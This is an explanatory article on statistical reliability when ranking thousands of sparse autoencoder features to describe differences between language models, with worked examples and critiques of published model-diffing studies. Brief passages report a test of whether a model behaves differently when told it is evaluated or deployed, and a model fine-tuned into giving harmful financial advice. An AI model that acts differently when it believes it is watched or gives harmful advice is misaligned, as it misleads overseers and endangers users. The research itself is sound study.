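# Multiple comparisons and statistical reliability when ranking thousands of sparse autoencoder features

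## How SAE features are ranked, and why testing thousands of them misleads

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that represents a language model's internal activations as sparse combinations of learned directions, called features. One SAE may have tens of thousands of features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of dogs or an apology. SAEs were first used to study how language models work internally, but researchers now also use them to compare texts. They run two models' responses through the same SAE, count how often each feature fires on each model's text, and treat the features with the largest differences as a description of how the models differ.

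Such a comparison covers every feature in the SAE but often uses about a thousand prompts. With so many features, some will differ noticeably between the two models by chance, even if the models behave identically, and sorting by the size of the difference puts those features at the top. This is the multiple comparisons problem. Geneticists faced the same problem when they began testing hundreds of thousands of genetic markers for a link with one disease. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, describes it for an SAE with 32,000 features, where a researcher looking for features related to sentiment may find hundreds, most of which may be false positives.

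### What an SAE computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers it represents every token as a list of numbers, the activation, written **x** below. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two steps of an SAE as an encoding

$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

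and a reconstruction

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}.$$

The list **a** has one entry for each feature. The function σ sets weak or negative entries to zero, so only a few features are active on any token. Each column of the matrix **W**<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature, and the reconstruction is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

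Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets **b** until the reconstruction comes close to the original while few features are active. In the version that Enkhbayar gives, training minimises the average of

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{a}\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, weighted by the constant λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

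Two choices made before training affect everything that follows: the dictionary width, which is the number of features (typically between 16,000 and 1 million), and the training seed, which sets the random starting point. The formula above does not determine which directions training finds, so two seeds can produce different sets of features from the same data and settings.

After training, each feature has a number but no label. To label one, Jiang and colleagues show a language model ten phrases on which the feature fires and ten on which it does not, and ask what the first ten have in common. The label is therefore a guess based on twenty phrases, and every later analysis of the feature uses it.

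The reader model is the model whose activations the SAE decomposes. It can process text written by any other model, so one SAE is enough to compare many models. Jiang and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on its layer 50 activations. Of the SAE's 65,536 features, 61,521 came with labels.

### From responses to a ranked list

A researcher might give the same 1,000 prompts to two models, A and B, and collect one response per prompt from each, for 2,000 texts in total. The reader model processes each text and the SAE encodes the activation at every token, so a 300-token response produces 300 lists of 65,536 numbers, one per feature. For each feature, the researcher keeps only the largest activation across the tokens, which leaves one list of 65,536 numbers per response, regardless of length. The researcher then converts each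 number to a yes or no, according to whether the feature fired on the response. Jiang and colleagues define the count as the number of documents with more than one activated token, which, read literally, is a little stricter than requiring the maximum to exceed zero.

The researcher then counts how many of each model's responses each feature fires on. If a feature labeled "asking a clarifying question" fires on 212 of A's responses and 150 of B's, its frequency difference is 21.2% minus 15.0%, or 6.2 percentage points. The researcher calculates this difference for all 65,536 features, sorts them by it, and reads the top of the list. The researcher, or a language model given the top features' labels, then writes hypotheses in plain language, such as "Model A asks more clarifying questions".

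Taking the maximum over tokens gives every feature more chances to fire in a longer response. Suppose a feature fires independently on one token in a thousand in both models' text. If model A's responses are 200 tokens long and model B's are 400, the feature will fire in 18% of A's responses and 33% of B's, a gap of 15 percentage points. The gap is real and would reappear with new prompts, but it reflects length rather than what the feature's label describes. Correcting for multiple testing does not remove this kind of confound.

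Besides the difference in frequency, researchers rank features by their correlation with a behaviour, by the difference in mean activation between two classes, or by a test on each feature (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*). All these scores measure association, so they don't establish what happens when someone changes a feature inside a model. In one of the paper's examples, Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language commonly spoken in Turkey. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider tests on four pairs of models and SAEs point the same way. The limitation matters less when comparing two models' texts, because the researcher wants to describe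 the texts and the features usually belong to a third model anyway, but a high rank is still no evidence about the mechanism that produced the text.

### One test, and then 65,536

Each feature has its own null hypothesis, which is the statement that a researcher tries to refute. Here, it states that the feature fires equally often on both models' responses, apart from chance differences in the sample. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. According to Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, a p-value is valid if, under the null hypothesis, the probability that it falls at or below any number *c* is at most *c*. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less will therefore reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. If the p-value is larger, the researcher makes no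 claim, since a larger p-value does not show that the two models are the same.

For a feature's frequency difference the calculation is short. If the feature fires on a share *p* of both models' responses, and each model has *n* responses, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

With *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points. Chance alone produces a difference of more than 2.6 points (1.96 standard errors) one time in twenty. A difference of 4 points is about three standard errors from zero, with a p-value of roughly 0.003. That would be fairly strong evidence for a feature the researcher had named in advance.

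Suppose the researcher tests all 65,536 features when the models do not differ at all. At a threshold of 0.05, the expected number of false positives is 65,536 × 0.05, or about 3,277. If every feature fired on 10% of responses, around 190 would show a difference of 4 points or more. The largest difference would average about 6 points, because the largest of 65,536 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 4.5 standard errors from zero. All of the top ten would show differences above roughly 5 points, and their labels would make it easy to invent explanations for them.

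The size of these chance differences depends on how often a feature fires:

| Share of responses on which the feature fires | Standard error, 1,000 responses per model | Largest of 65,536 independent chance differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 points | about 2 points |
| 10% | 1.3 points | about 6 points |
| 50% | 2.2 points | about 10 points |

A real dictionary has both rare and common features, so in a ranking by raw difference, the features that reach the top by chance will mostly be ones that fire on about half of all responses. A rare feature with a real difference of 2 points can rank far below them.

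The formula behind these figures treats the two models' responses as separate samples, although both models answered the same prompts. A prompt about Python tends to set off the same features in both responses, which makes the difference less noisy. If the two models' firings have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the standard error for a 10% feature drops from 1.3 points to 0.95, and the largest chance difference drops from 6 points to a little over 4. A paired test accounts for this correlation. The figures also wrongly assume that the 65,536 features vary independently.

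### Correcting for the number of tests

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false discovery among all the tests made. If there are no real effects, it exceeds one half with 14 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, and is practically 1 with 65,536. The Bonferroni correction limits this probability by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the family-wise error rate at 0.05 over 65,536 features, a researcher rejects only null hypotheses with p-values of at most 0.05/65,536, about 7.6 in ten million. For a feature that fires on 10% of responses, the difference must then reach about 6.6 points.

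The correction works because the probability of making at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate error probabilities, however the tests depend on one another. It also makes the threshold so strict that many real differences fall short of it.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that researchers often do not need such a strict guarantee. When screening chemicals for possible drugs, for instance, a few false leads do little harm, and follow-up work becomes a burden only when too large a fraction of the leads are false. They proposed controlling the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of discoveries that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no discoveries. A list of 200 features at an FDR of 0.05 should contain about ten false ones on average. Reading an SAE ranking is also a screening problem, at least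 when someone checks the top features afterwards.

In their procedure, the researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th with a limit of *i*/*m* times the target rate *q*. The researcher then finds the largest *i* at which the p-value is within its limit and rejects the null hypotheses for the *i* smallest p-values. The example below uses five invented p-values and *q* = 0.05.

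| Rank *i* | p-value | Limit (*i*/5 × 0.05) | Uncorrected, 0.05 | Bonferroni, 0.01 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.01 | reject | reject | reject |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.02 | reject | – | reject |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | reject | – | reject |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | reject | – | – |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 | – | – | – |

The third-smallest p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure rejects the first three null hypotheses. This includes the second, even though its p-value of 0.024 exceeds its own limit of 0.02. In a real example, Benjamini and Hochberg applied their procedure to 15 p-values from a trial of two heart attack treatments. The Bonferroni correction gave three discoveries and their procedure gave four. The fourth was the reduction in deaths, which the trial's conclusion relied on.

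The p-value threshold rises with the number of features the procedure declares different. If it declares 1,000 of 65,536 features different, the threshold is about 0.00076, a thousand times the Bonferroni threshold, and a 10% feature needs a difference of only 4.5 points. If no feature differs, every discovery is false, so the FDR equals the probability of making any discovery. For two identical models, the procedure at an FDR level of 0.05 should therefore return no features at least 95% of the time. Benjamini and Hochberg proved these results for independent tests.

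### When features fire together

SAE features are not independent. For example, separate features for brackets, Python and explanations of functions may all fire on the same responses containing code. If model A happens to produce code on a few more prompts than model B, all these features move up the ranking together. A researcher who finds eight code features in the top twenty may count them as eight pieces of evidence, even though they all reflect the same chance difference in how often the models produced code.

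Dependence between features doesn't change the expected number of false positives, 3,277, because expected values add whether or not the features are independent. If the features were independent, the count would fall within about 110 of 3,277 in 95% of repetitions, but when they are correlated, it may be far lower in one comparison and far higher in the next.

When features are correlated, the largest difference expected by chance is smaller, because there are fewer independent chances for an extreme result. If the 65,536 features were 1,000 groups of exact copies, the largest chance difference for features active in 10% of responses would be about 4.6 percentage points instead of 6. The Bonferroni correction is still valid here, but stricter than necessary. A permutation test shuffles which responses belong to each model. This preserves the correlations between features, so the test can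 estimate the right threshold from the data.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when tests are independent or have a certain form of positive dependence. Shang and Guo (2026) note in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure* that under arbitrary dependence, the guarantee weakens by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. For *m* tests, that factor is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*. It is about 11.7 for 65,536 tests, so a nominal 5% false discovery rate is only guaranteed to be at most about 58%. The Benjamini-Yekutieli variant restores the full guarantee by dividing the p-value thresholds by the same factor, but it misses many real effects as a result.

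Few statisticians expected the loss to be that bad in practice. For two-sided tests on correlated normal data, which feature comparisons normally use, a long-standing conjecture held that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the FDR at or below its target whatever the correlations. In 2026 Dobriban found a counterexample, with an FDR above 0.0104 at a target of 0.01. Lei (2026) then showed, in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, that the conjecture fails at every target. The worst-case FDR is at least 0.063 for a target of 0.05, and at least 0.121 for a target of 0.10. These figures are lower bounds, so the true worst case may be higher, but Lei constructed the cases to inflate the FDR, and SAE features need not resemble them. Shang and Guo prove an upper bound that does not grow with the number of tests, but only when correlations weaken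 as tests get farther apart in the list. The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so that condition does not carry over directly.

The FDR is the average share of false discoveries over hypothetical repetitions of the analysis. For someone reading a single ranked list, the variation around that average is probably the larger worry. *On empirical distribution function of high-dimensional Gaussian vector components* (2012) repeats a warning from the statisticians Lehmann and Romano that controlling the average does not stop the actual share from varying. When features are strongly correlated, an FDR of 5% can mean that many lists contain no false discoveries and an occasional list consists mostly of them.

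### Why the top differences are too large

A feature may pass every correction and still have an inflated frequency difference. Each observed difference is the true difference plus sampling noise. Features reach the top partly because their true difference is large and partly because noise raised the observed one, so the noise among top features is positive on average. Geneticists call this the winner's curse. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, distinguish ranking bias, which comes from sorting many estimates and looking at the highest, from selection bias, which comes from reporting only estimates that cross a strict threshold.

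Suppose a feature's true firing rate is 12% on model A's responses and 8% on model B's. The true difference is 4 points, and the standard error is again 1.3. The feature passes the Bonferroni threshold of 6.6 points only if sampling error adds at least 2.6 points to the measured difference, which happens in about one comparison out of forty. When it does pass, the models really do differ on that feature, but the reported difference averages about 7.1 points, nearly double the true one.

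*The projack*, a paper on ranking bias, describes a psoriasis study that compared 1,350 patients with 1,400 healthy people on 480,000 genetic markers. The researchers then tested ten of the most significant markers in a larger sample of 5,000 patients and 5,000 controls, and all ten showed weaker effects. The strongest initial effect shrank comparatively little, so a top-ranked effect can be real despite the winner's curse. But a follow-up study planned around the inflated first estimates will be too small and may fail to replicate a real effect.

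How much to shrink a top-ranked difference depends on how large true differences usually are. If the true differences across a dictionary centre on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, their variance is 1, while the noise for a 10% feature has a variance of 1.8. The best estimate of such a feature's true difference is then its observed difference multiplied by 1/(1 + 1.8), or 0.36, so an observed 6 points becomes about 2. The empirical Bayes method that Forde and colleagues review also shrinks estimates, but it uses the distribution of all the estimates instead of assuming a shape for the true effects. It is less reliable in the tails, where there are few estimates, and the top-ranked features are in the tail. A simpler remedy is to estimate the difference on data not used for the ranking. This leaves less data for the ranking, which lowers the chance of finding real effects and makes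 the estimates noisier.

### What else can change the list

The ranking depends on which prompts and responses happened to enter the sample. A different thousand prompts would give a different ranking, and a second run on the same prompts might too, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. P-values, bootstrapping (which repeatedly resamples the data) and held-out prompts all address this instability, but only for the population that the prompts represent. A thousand prompts from one chat website support a conclusion about that website's users, but perhaps not about programmers or schoolchildren.

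The choice of SAE also adds uncertainty to the ranking. A p-value for the difference in a feature's frequency between two sets of responses treats the feature as fixed. It doesn't account for the possibility that another training seed might have produced no such feature, or that a wider dictionary might have split it into several narrower ones, each with a smaller difference and a lower rank. Collecting more responses doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it only gives more precise frequencies for the features in this one dictionary. To learn how much the ranking depends on the SAE, a researcher has to run the same texts through a different one.

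A feature's label can be wrong even when its counts are stable. Jiang and colleagues relabelled the top 200 features in their model comparisons because some of the existing labels were bad. They also ran a test with a known answer, in which one model answered the same questions in different tones. For a casual tone, the top feature's label described slang and informal speech. For an imaginative tone, the top label described groups of people gathering to share stories in atmospheric settings. That feature may well have fired more often on the imaginative responses, but a researcher who did not already know the answer could have relied on the label and reported that the model tended to write about such gatherings.

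## Ranking by raw difference: comparing Grok-4 with nine other models

When Jiang and colleagues compared language models, they ranked features by the raw difference in frequency and did not calculate p-values. Their main finding was that xAI's Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous requests more often than nine other leading models. In one example, a riddle describes eggs going in and out of a carton, then asks how many have left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket before the question, answered it under several readings and asked for more context.

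The paper first appeared in December 2025, and the machine learning conference ICML accepted it in 2026. The later version repeats some experiments with SAEs for two smaller Gemma models, but it adds no significance test to the model comparisons.

### From 200 features to ten hypotheses

The main comparison covered ten models: Grok-4, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and two versions of Qwen3-235B. Each answered the same 1,000 prompts, sampled from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Llama 3.3 70B then processed the responses, and its 65,536-feature SAE recorded which features fired on each.

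Jiang and colleagues kept the 200 features with the largest frequency differences, requiring a difference of more than 3 percentage points. They relabelled these features and gave another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, each feature's new label, its frequency difference, one response on which it fired, and one on which it didn't. They asked the model to name the most significant and interesting differences in at most ten hypotheses. It could merge overlapping features and ignore any whose label did not match the text.

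Finally, a language model judged, yes or no, whether each response had the property in the hypothesis, with instructions to answer no when unsure. The verified difference is the share of yes answers for one model minus the share for the other. Jiang and colleagues call a hypothesis valid if this difference exceeds 1 percentage point.

The paper compares the SAE with two methods that use only language models. In both, a model reads the responses to each prompt side by side and lists the differences. One method then summarises these lists, and the other groups similar differences into ten clusters and describes each cluster.

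### What the comparisons found

The first experiment compared each of three target models, Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other nine models. A second compared LLaVA-Next, a model that handles images and text, with Vicuna-7B, the language model it was built from. In a third, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 2,000 programming problems with an added instruction telling it that it was being evaluated, with one telling it that it was deployed in production, and with neither.

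| Comparison | Valid SAE hypotheses | Verified differences, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 and nine others | 4 | 19.3 to 46.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B and nine others | 4 | 2.6 to 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and nine others | 2 | 1.2 and 50.9 |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | 4 | 1.3 to 15.9 |
| Deployment instruction and none | 5 | 13.0 to 18.2 |
| Evaluation instruction and none | 6 | 13.0 to 23.4 |

Grok-4 differed most in offering further help or inviting the user to continue, GPT-OSS-120B in using tables, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in opening with phrases such as "Of course!" or "Certainly!".

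With the evaluation instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash restated problems more formally and explained its solutions step by step. But the deployment instruction had a similar effect, so the change may have little to do with evaluation. Any short system prompt might make the model more methodical, and the experiment didn't include a neutral prompt to test this.

The size of a verified difference also depends on how the hypothesis is worded. In the main results, Grok-4 "clarifies ambiguities" 20 points more often, but in the appendix a hypothesis about explicitly requesting more context gives a difference of 45.6 points. For LLaVA-Next, the main results give 8.6 points for odd insertions of words like "everybody" or "nobody", while the appendix gives 15.9 points for appeals to common knowledge, including generalised claims about everyone. These two hypotheses probably describe much the same features,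 and a standard error would not account for the gap between their results.

Jiang and colleagues also compared each method's verification rate, the share of its hypotheses that turned out to be valid. The SAE had a higher rate than the other two methods when many models were involved and a similar rate in two-way comparisons. Its hypotheses also showed larger differences on average. An earlier account of the work, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (Nick and Lily, 2025), averaged the differences for valid hypotheses only, giving 7.03 points for LLaVA-Next and between 26 and 47 points for the three frontier models. Because these averages exclude failed hypotheses, they have to be read together with the verification rate.

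The SAE also used fewer tokens to generate the hypotheses. For the three frontier models it used 3.5 million, compared with 25.3 million and 27.5 million for the other methods. For LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B it used 0.7 million, compared with 1.7 million and 1.3 million. Most of the difference arises because the SAE has to process each response only once, however many comparisons follow.

These totals cover generating hypotheses but not checking them. The judge must read all the responses again for every hypothesis. In the ten-model comparison, Llama used 2.4 million tokens to read them once, so checking two hypotheses would probably use more tokens than generating all of them did. Checking a hypothesis takes the same number of tokens whichever method produced it.

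### What stands in for a significance test

The ranking uses two fixed cutoffs in place of a significance test. A feature needs a difference of 3 points to enter the list, and a hypothesis needs a difference of 1 point to count as valid. Neither cutoff depends on the number of features, the number of prompts or how often the feature fires.

In a two-model comparison, many features can exceed the 3-point cutoff by chance. If two models behaved identically and every feature fired on 10% of their responses, about 830 of 65,536 features would exceed 3 points in each direction. If the two models' firings had a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, about 50 would. Features that fire on 1% of responses would almost never reach 3 points by chance, so the actual number of chance differences depends heavily on how many features fire often.

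The 1-point cutoff is looser still. Suppose a hypothesis describes a property that both models show in 10% of their responses. With 1,000 new responses from each, the difference would exceed 1 point in the predicted direction about 23% of the time, so two or three out of ten such hypotheses would count as valid.

According to the appendix, though, the judge scored each document in the datasets being compared, which are the same responses that produced the ranking. This check can expose a bad label. If a feature is labeled "sarcasm" but fires on quotation marks, the judge will find no matching difference in sarcasm. The check is much less effective against selection bias. If Grok-4 happened to ask more clarifying questions than usual in this sample, the feature for clarifying questions would fire more often, and the judge would correctly count more of them in the same responses.

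How much of a chance difference survives depends on how closely the judge agrees with the feature. Let *r* be the correlation, across responses, between the feature firing and the judge answering yes. If both happen equally often and the models do not really differ, a chance difference of *d* in the feature leads to an expected verified difference of

$$E[D_{judge} \mid D_{feature} = d] = r\,d .$$

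With *r* = 0.5, a feature that reached the top with a chance difference of 6 points would have an expected verified difference of 3 points. At a frequency of 10%, it would pass the 1-point cutoff about 96% of the time. On responses to held-out prompts, the expected difference would be zero, and the feature would pass 23% of the time. *r* is higher when the label describes the feature better, so the judge confirms more of the chance difference.

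A correction is harder to design because Gemini 2.5 Flash selects and merges features between the ranking and the judge. It does this partly by how interesting the features seem, so the final hypotheses are neither the top ten features nor a random sample of the 200. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests would not account for the earlier search through 65,536 features, and a correction for 65,536 would treat each hypothesis as a single feature when it may combine several.

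### Subtracting the highest of nine

With more than two models, Jiang and colleagues subtract the highest frequency among the others from the target's frequency. For a feature that fires on a share $\hat p_{target}$ of the target's responses and a share $\hat p_j$ of the responses of another model *j*, the statistic is

$$T = \hat p_{target} - \max_j \hat p_j .$$

A feature therefore ranks high only if it fires more often on the target's responses than on those of every other model. If a feature fires on 40% of Grok-4's responses, 25% of GPT-5's and less than 25% of each other model's, *T* is 15 percentage points.

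Suppose all ten models have the same true rate of 10%. With 1,000 responses per model, each measured frequency has a standard error of 0.95 points, and the highest of the other nine frequencies averages about 1.4 points above the true rate. *T* therefore averages about −1.4 points and is positive for only one feature in ten. In a two-model comparison, the difference would average zero and be positive for half the features.

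This makes the largest chance differences much smaller. Among 65,536 independent features with a frequency of 10%, the largest *T* would be a little over 3 points, compared with about 6 points for two models. A hypothesis with no real difference would pass the 1-point cutoff on new responses about 1.4% of the time instead of 23%. This may partly explain why the SAE's hypotheses held up better than those of the other methods in the ten-model comparisons, although the other methods faced the same cutoff.

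The extra strictness depends on all the models being alike. If one other model has the same rate as the target and the remaining eight are far below it, the maximum is nearly always that model's frequency, so *T* averages zero and varies as much as an ordinary two-model difference. To hold whenever the target is not truly the highest, a threshold must therefore be at least as high as the two-model threshold.

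Selection may have slightly inflated the largest differences, but it could not have created them. With 1,000 responses per model, the standard error of a difference is at most 2.2 points, whatever the feature frequencies. The 20-point difference for clarifying ambiguities is about nine standard errors, and the 46-point difference for inviting interaction is about twenty. The largest difference expected by chance across the whole dictionary is about four and a half standard errors.

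The statistic misses habits that the target shares with even one other model. If Grok-4 and GPT-5 both asked for clarification in 60% of responses and the other models did so in 10%, *T* would be zero for both. GPT-OSS-120B is compared with GPT-5, another OpenAI model, so habits they share will not appear among GPT-OSS-120B's distinctive traits. A high *T* also does not identify what a model does less often than the rest.

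Jiang and colleagues used a different filter to study how five OpenAI models changed, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. They kept the features whose frequency rose with every new model and sorted them by the total increase. If all five models behaved identically, each of the 120 possible orderings of the models by a feature's frequency would be equally likely, so about 546 of 65,536 features would rise at every step by chance. Ties among rare features would lower that number. A steady rise is therefore weak evidence for any one feature, and most of the evidence comes from the size of the increase. A judge also checked the resulting hypotheses and found, for example, that models from GPT-4.1 onward offered personalised follow-ups.

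### The small differences for LLaVA-Next

Chance could more easily explain the differences between LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B, because the comparison involves only two models and the differences are smaller. The main results include differences of 8.6 points for the "everybody" and "nobody" insertions and 5 points for sarcastic language. For features that fire on 10% of responses, the largest difference expected by chance among 65,536 features is about 6 points, or a little over 4 if the two models' firings have a correlation of 0.5. The 8.6-point difference is above both figures, and the 5-point difference is between them.

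This comparison is rough. The chance maximum applies to feature frequencies, but the 8.6 and 5 points are based on the shares of responses that the judge labeled yes. Both models answered the same prompts, which reduces the noise by an unknown amount. The chance maximum also depends on how often a feature fires, and Jiang and colleagues list the differences but not the two frequencies used to calculate each one.

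The missing frequencies matter most for the smallest differences. One valid hypothesis is that LLaVA-Next produces corrupted or non-Latin characters 1.3 points more often than Vicuna-7B, a difference of 13 responses in 1,000. If LLaVA-Next did this 13 times and Vicuna-7B never did, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.0002, which would be strong evidence if the property had been chosen in advance. If the counts were 113 for LLaVA-Next and 100 for Vicuna-7B, the difference would still pass the 1-point cutoff, but the p-value would be about 0.35 and the difference could easily be noise.

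In one example, LLaVA-Next refuses a sexual request in standard language and then adds "nobody likes a dirty talker". This gives the result some support that the numbers do not, because a language model would be unlikely to produce such a strange ending often without some cause in its training. But Jiang and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the hypothesis, so it shows that the behaviour exists but doesn't measure how much more common it is in LLaVA-Next.

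### Recovering known differences

Jiang and colleagues also tested the ranking on datasets with known differences. One test compared film descriptions from a single genre with 500 descriptions from other genres. The other compared ordinary chatbot responses with versions in a different tone, such as casual or organized. GPT-5 scored how well the labels of the top five features matched the known genre or tone, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for no relation.

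The SAE averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. As a baseline, GPT-5 read both datasets and described the main difference in one sentence. Its descriptions scored higher on genres (0.90) and about the same on tones (0.78). The SAE's top feature for romance films had a label about "will they/won't they" writing, which counted as related. For musicals, the top feature's label described developing a creative scenario and scored 0.

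These scores measure whether a difference the researchers built into the data appears near the top, but not how many false differences appear beside it. The researchers instructed GPT-5 to base its score on the closest match when comparing several items, so one good label among five could earn full marks even if the other four described nothing real. All the test datasets also differed strongly by design, whereas false discoveries are most troublesome when the true differences are small or absent.

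### The case for a screening tool

False leads do limited harm if someone checks them before relying on them. Benjamini and Hochberg gave this as a reason to control the share of false leads instead of the chance of finding any. The ranking by raw difference controls neither, so nobody knows in advance how many of its hypotheses are false. But it reduces 65,536 features to at most ten plain-language hypotheses, and checking a false one takes a researcher one more round of prompts and judging. A strict threshold would do more harm if it removed a real but unexpected behaviour, since nobody would then know to look for it. A list of questions written in advance would probably omit behaviour like the odd endings in LLaVA-Next's refusals.

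Methods that don't use an SAE also confirm some of the leads. Clustering the same responses produced the hypothesis that Grok-4 ends with an open invitation to continue, with a verified difference of 46.1 points, compared with 46.3 for the SAE. It also produced the hypothesis that GPT-OSS-120B relies heavily on tables, with a difference of 34.6 points, compared with 38.1 for the SAE. This agreement makes it unlikely that either result is an artifact of the SAE, but either could still be an artifact of the 1,000 prompts.

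Tolerating false leads is reasonable only while people treat them as leads. In their lay summary for the conference, Jiang and colleagues present as a finding that Grok-4 "surprisingly expresses more caution around ambiguous queries" than other frontier models. A difference of 20 points or more can support that claim for prompts like those in the sample. But the same procedure also labeled as valid a 1.2-point difference in sarcastic or insincere agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That difference amounts to 12 responses in 1,000 and needs to be checked on new responses before anyone reports it as a trait of the model.

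## Checking the top differences on held-out prompts

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) added a validation step to Jiang and colleagues' SAE method. They generated hypotheses from two models' responses to 1,000 prompts, then tested them on responses to 500 held-out prompts. All the prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

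They used the same reader model and SAE as Jiang and colleagues, with two main changes. The reader processed each response together with its prompt, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one. Only the response tokens counted towards a feature's activation. They also generated 40 hypotheses instead of ten, to match the number produced by a rival method that uses no SAE. The rival method resembles the clustering method in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, but it keeps a cluster only if at least 65% of its differences point to the same model.

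### Frequency, accuracy and acceptance

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acts as the judge. It reads a hypothesis, a prompt and both models' responses, and decides whether the first response shows the behaviour more strongly, the second does, or neither. It does not know which model the hypothesis names, and the order of the responses is random. Out of *n* prompts, let *n*<sub>+</sub> be the number on which the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, and *n*<sub>−</sub> the number on which it picks the other model. Kempf and colleagues define

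$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}.$$

Suppose the hypothesis is that model B uses more tables. If the judge picks B on 45 of 500 prompts, A on 5 and neither on 450, the frequency is 10% (50 of 500) and the accuracy is 90% (45 of 50). An accuracy of 50% means the hypothesis does not help tell the models apart. The judge's instructions list four tie-breakers to apply before answering "neither", which probably raises the frequency of vaguely worded hypotheses.

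The acceptance rate is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirms on the 1,000 prompts that produced them. It cannot show that a difference will recur on other prompts, because the hypotheses already describe these responses and a competent judge should find the difference in them even if it arose by chance. A low rate is more informative because it suggests that the labels or summaries do not match the text. Kempf and colleagues therefore treat acceptance as a consistency check and remove the hypotheses that fail it. In one experiment they report results for only 15 of the 40 SAE hypotheses, so the filter seems to have removed the other 25.

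### Three comparisons

The first experiment compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a copy that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such training can make a model give harmful advice on other subjects. Both methods found the harmful advice. The rival method described it directly, while an SAE hypothesis described counter-intuitive and potentially harmful advice, "often presented as a simplified or overly confident solution". The SAE method also found that the fine-tuned model favored aggressive growth strategies in business. Only the rival method found that the fine-tuned model gave much shorter answers and made more factual errors.

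In the second, researchers had fine-tuned Gemma-2-9b-it to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption. Both correctly showed that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive answers, but this was a side effect of the training.

Kempf and colleagues then investigated why the method had missed the fine-tuned model's assumption that the user was female. The model did assume this when asked what to wear to a wedding, so the training had worked. But another language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to reveal the assumption. They generated 200 responses per model to each of those 57 prompts, and both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. A larger test on 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. A held-out set can test the hypotheses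 a method produces, but it can't show whether the method missed any.

The third experiment compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. Both methods found that the preview used more structured formatting. The differences were subtler than in the other two experiments, where both methods averaged more than 87% accuracy. Here, the SAE hypotheses averaged 72.3% and the rival method's averaged 63.4%.

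A text search confirmed one of these differences. Markdown tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's, a difference of 13.2 points. On the held-out prompts, the rival method's hypothesis about tables had a frequency of 11.4% and an accuracy of 96.5%, or a net difference of 10.6 points. The two differences are reasonably close, and the search is stronger evidence because it relies on neither an SAE nor a judge. Equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language, also rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

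Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the SAE's hypotheses were more often about particular symbols or words. For the tables, the SAE reported more pipe and hyphen characters, while the rival method reported that the preview used tables to organise information.

### Why the split works

A p-value is valid only if the researcher chose the hypothesis before looking at the data used to test it. The 40 hypotheses here come from only the first 1,000 prompts, so the 500 held-out prompts can be used to test them. Chance differences in the first set have no tendency to recur in the second, and the held-out estimate of each difference is free of the winner's curse.

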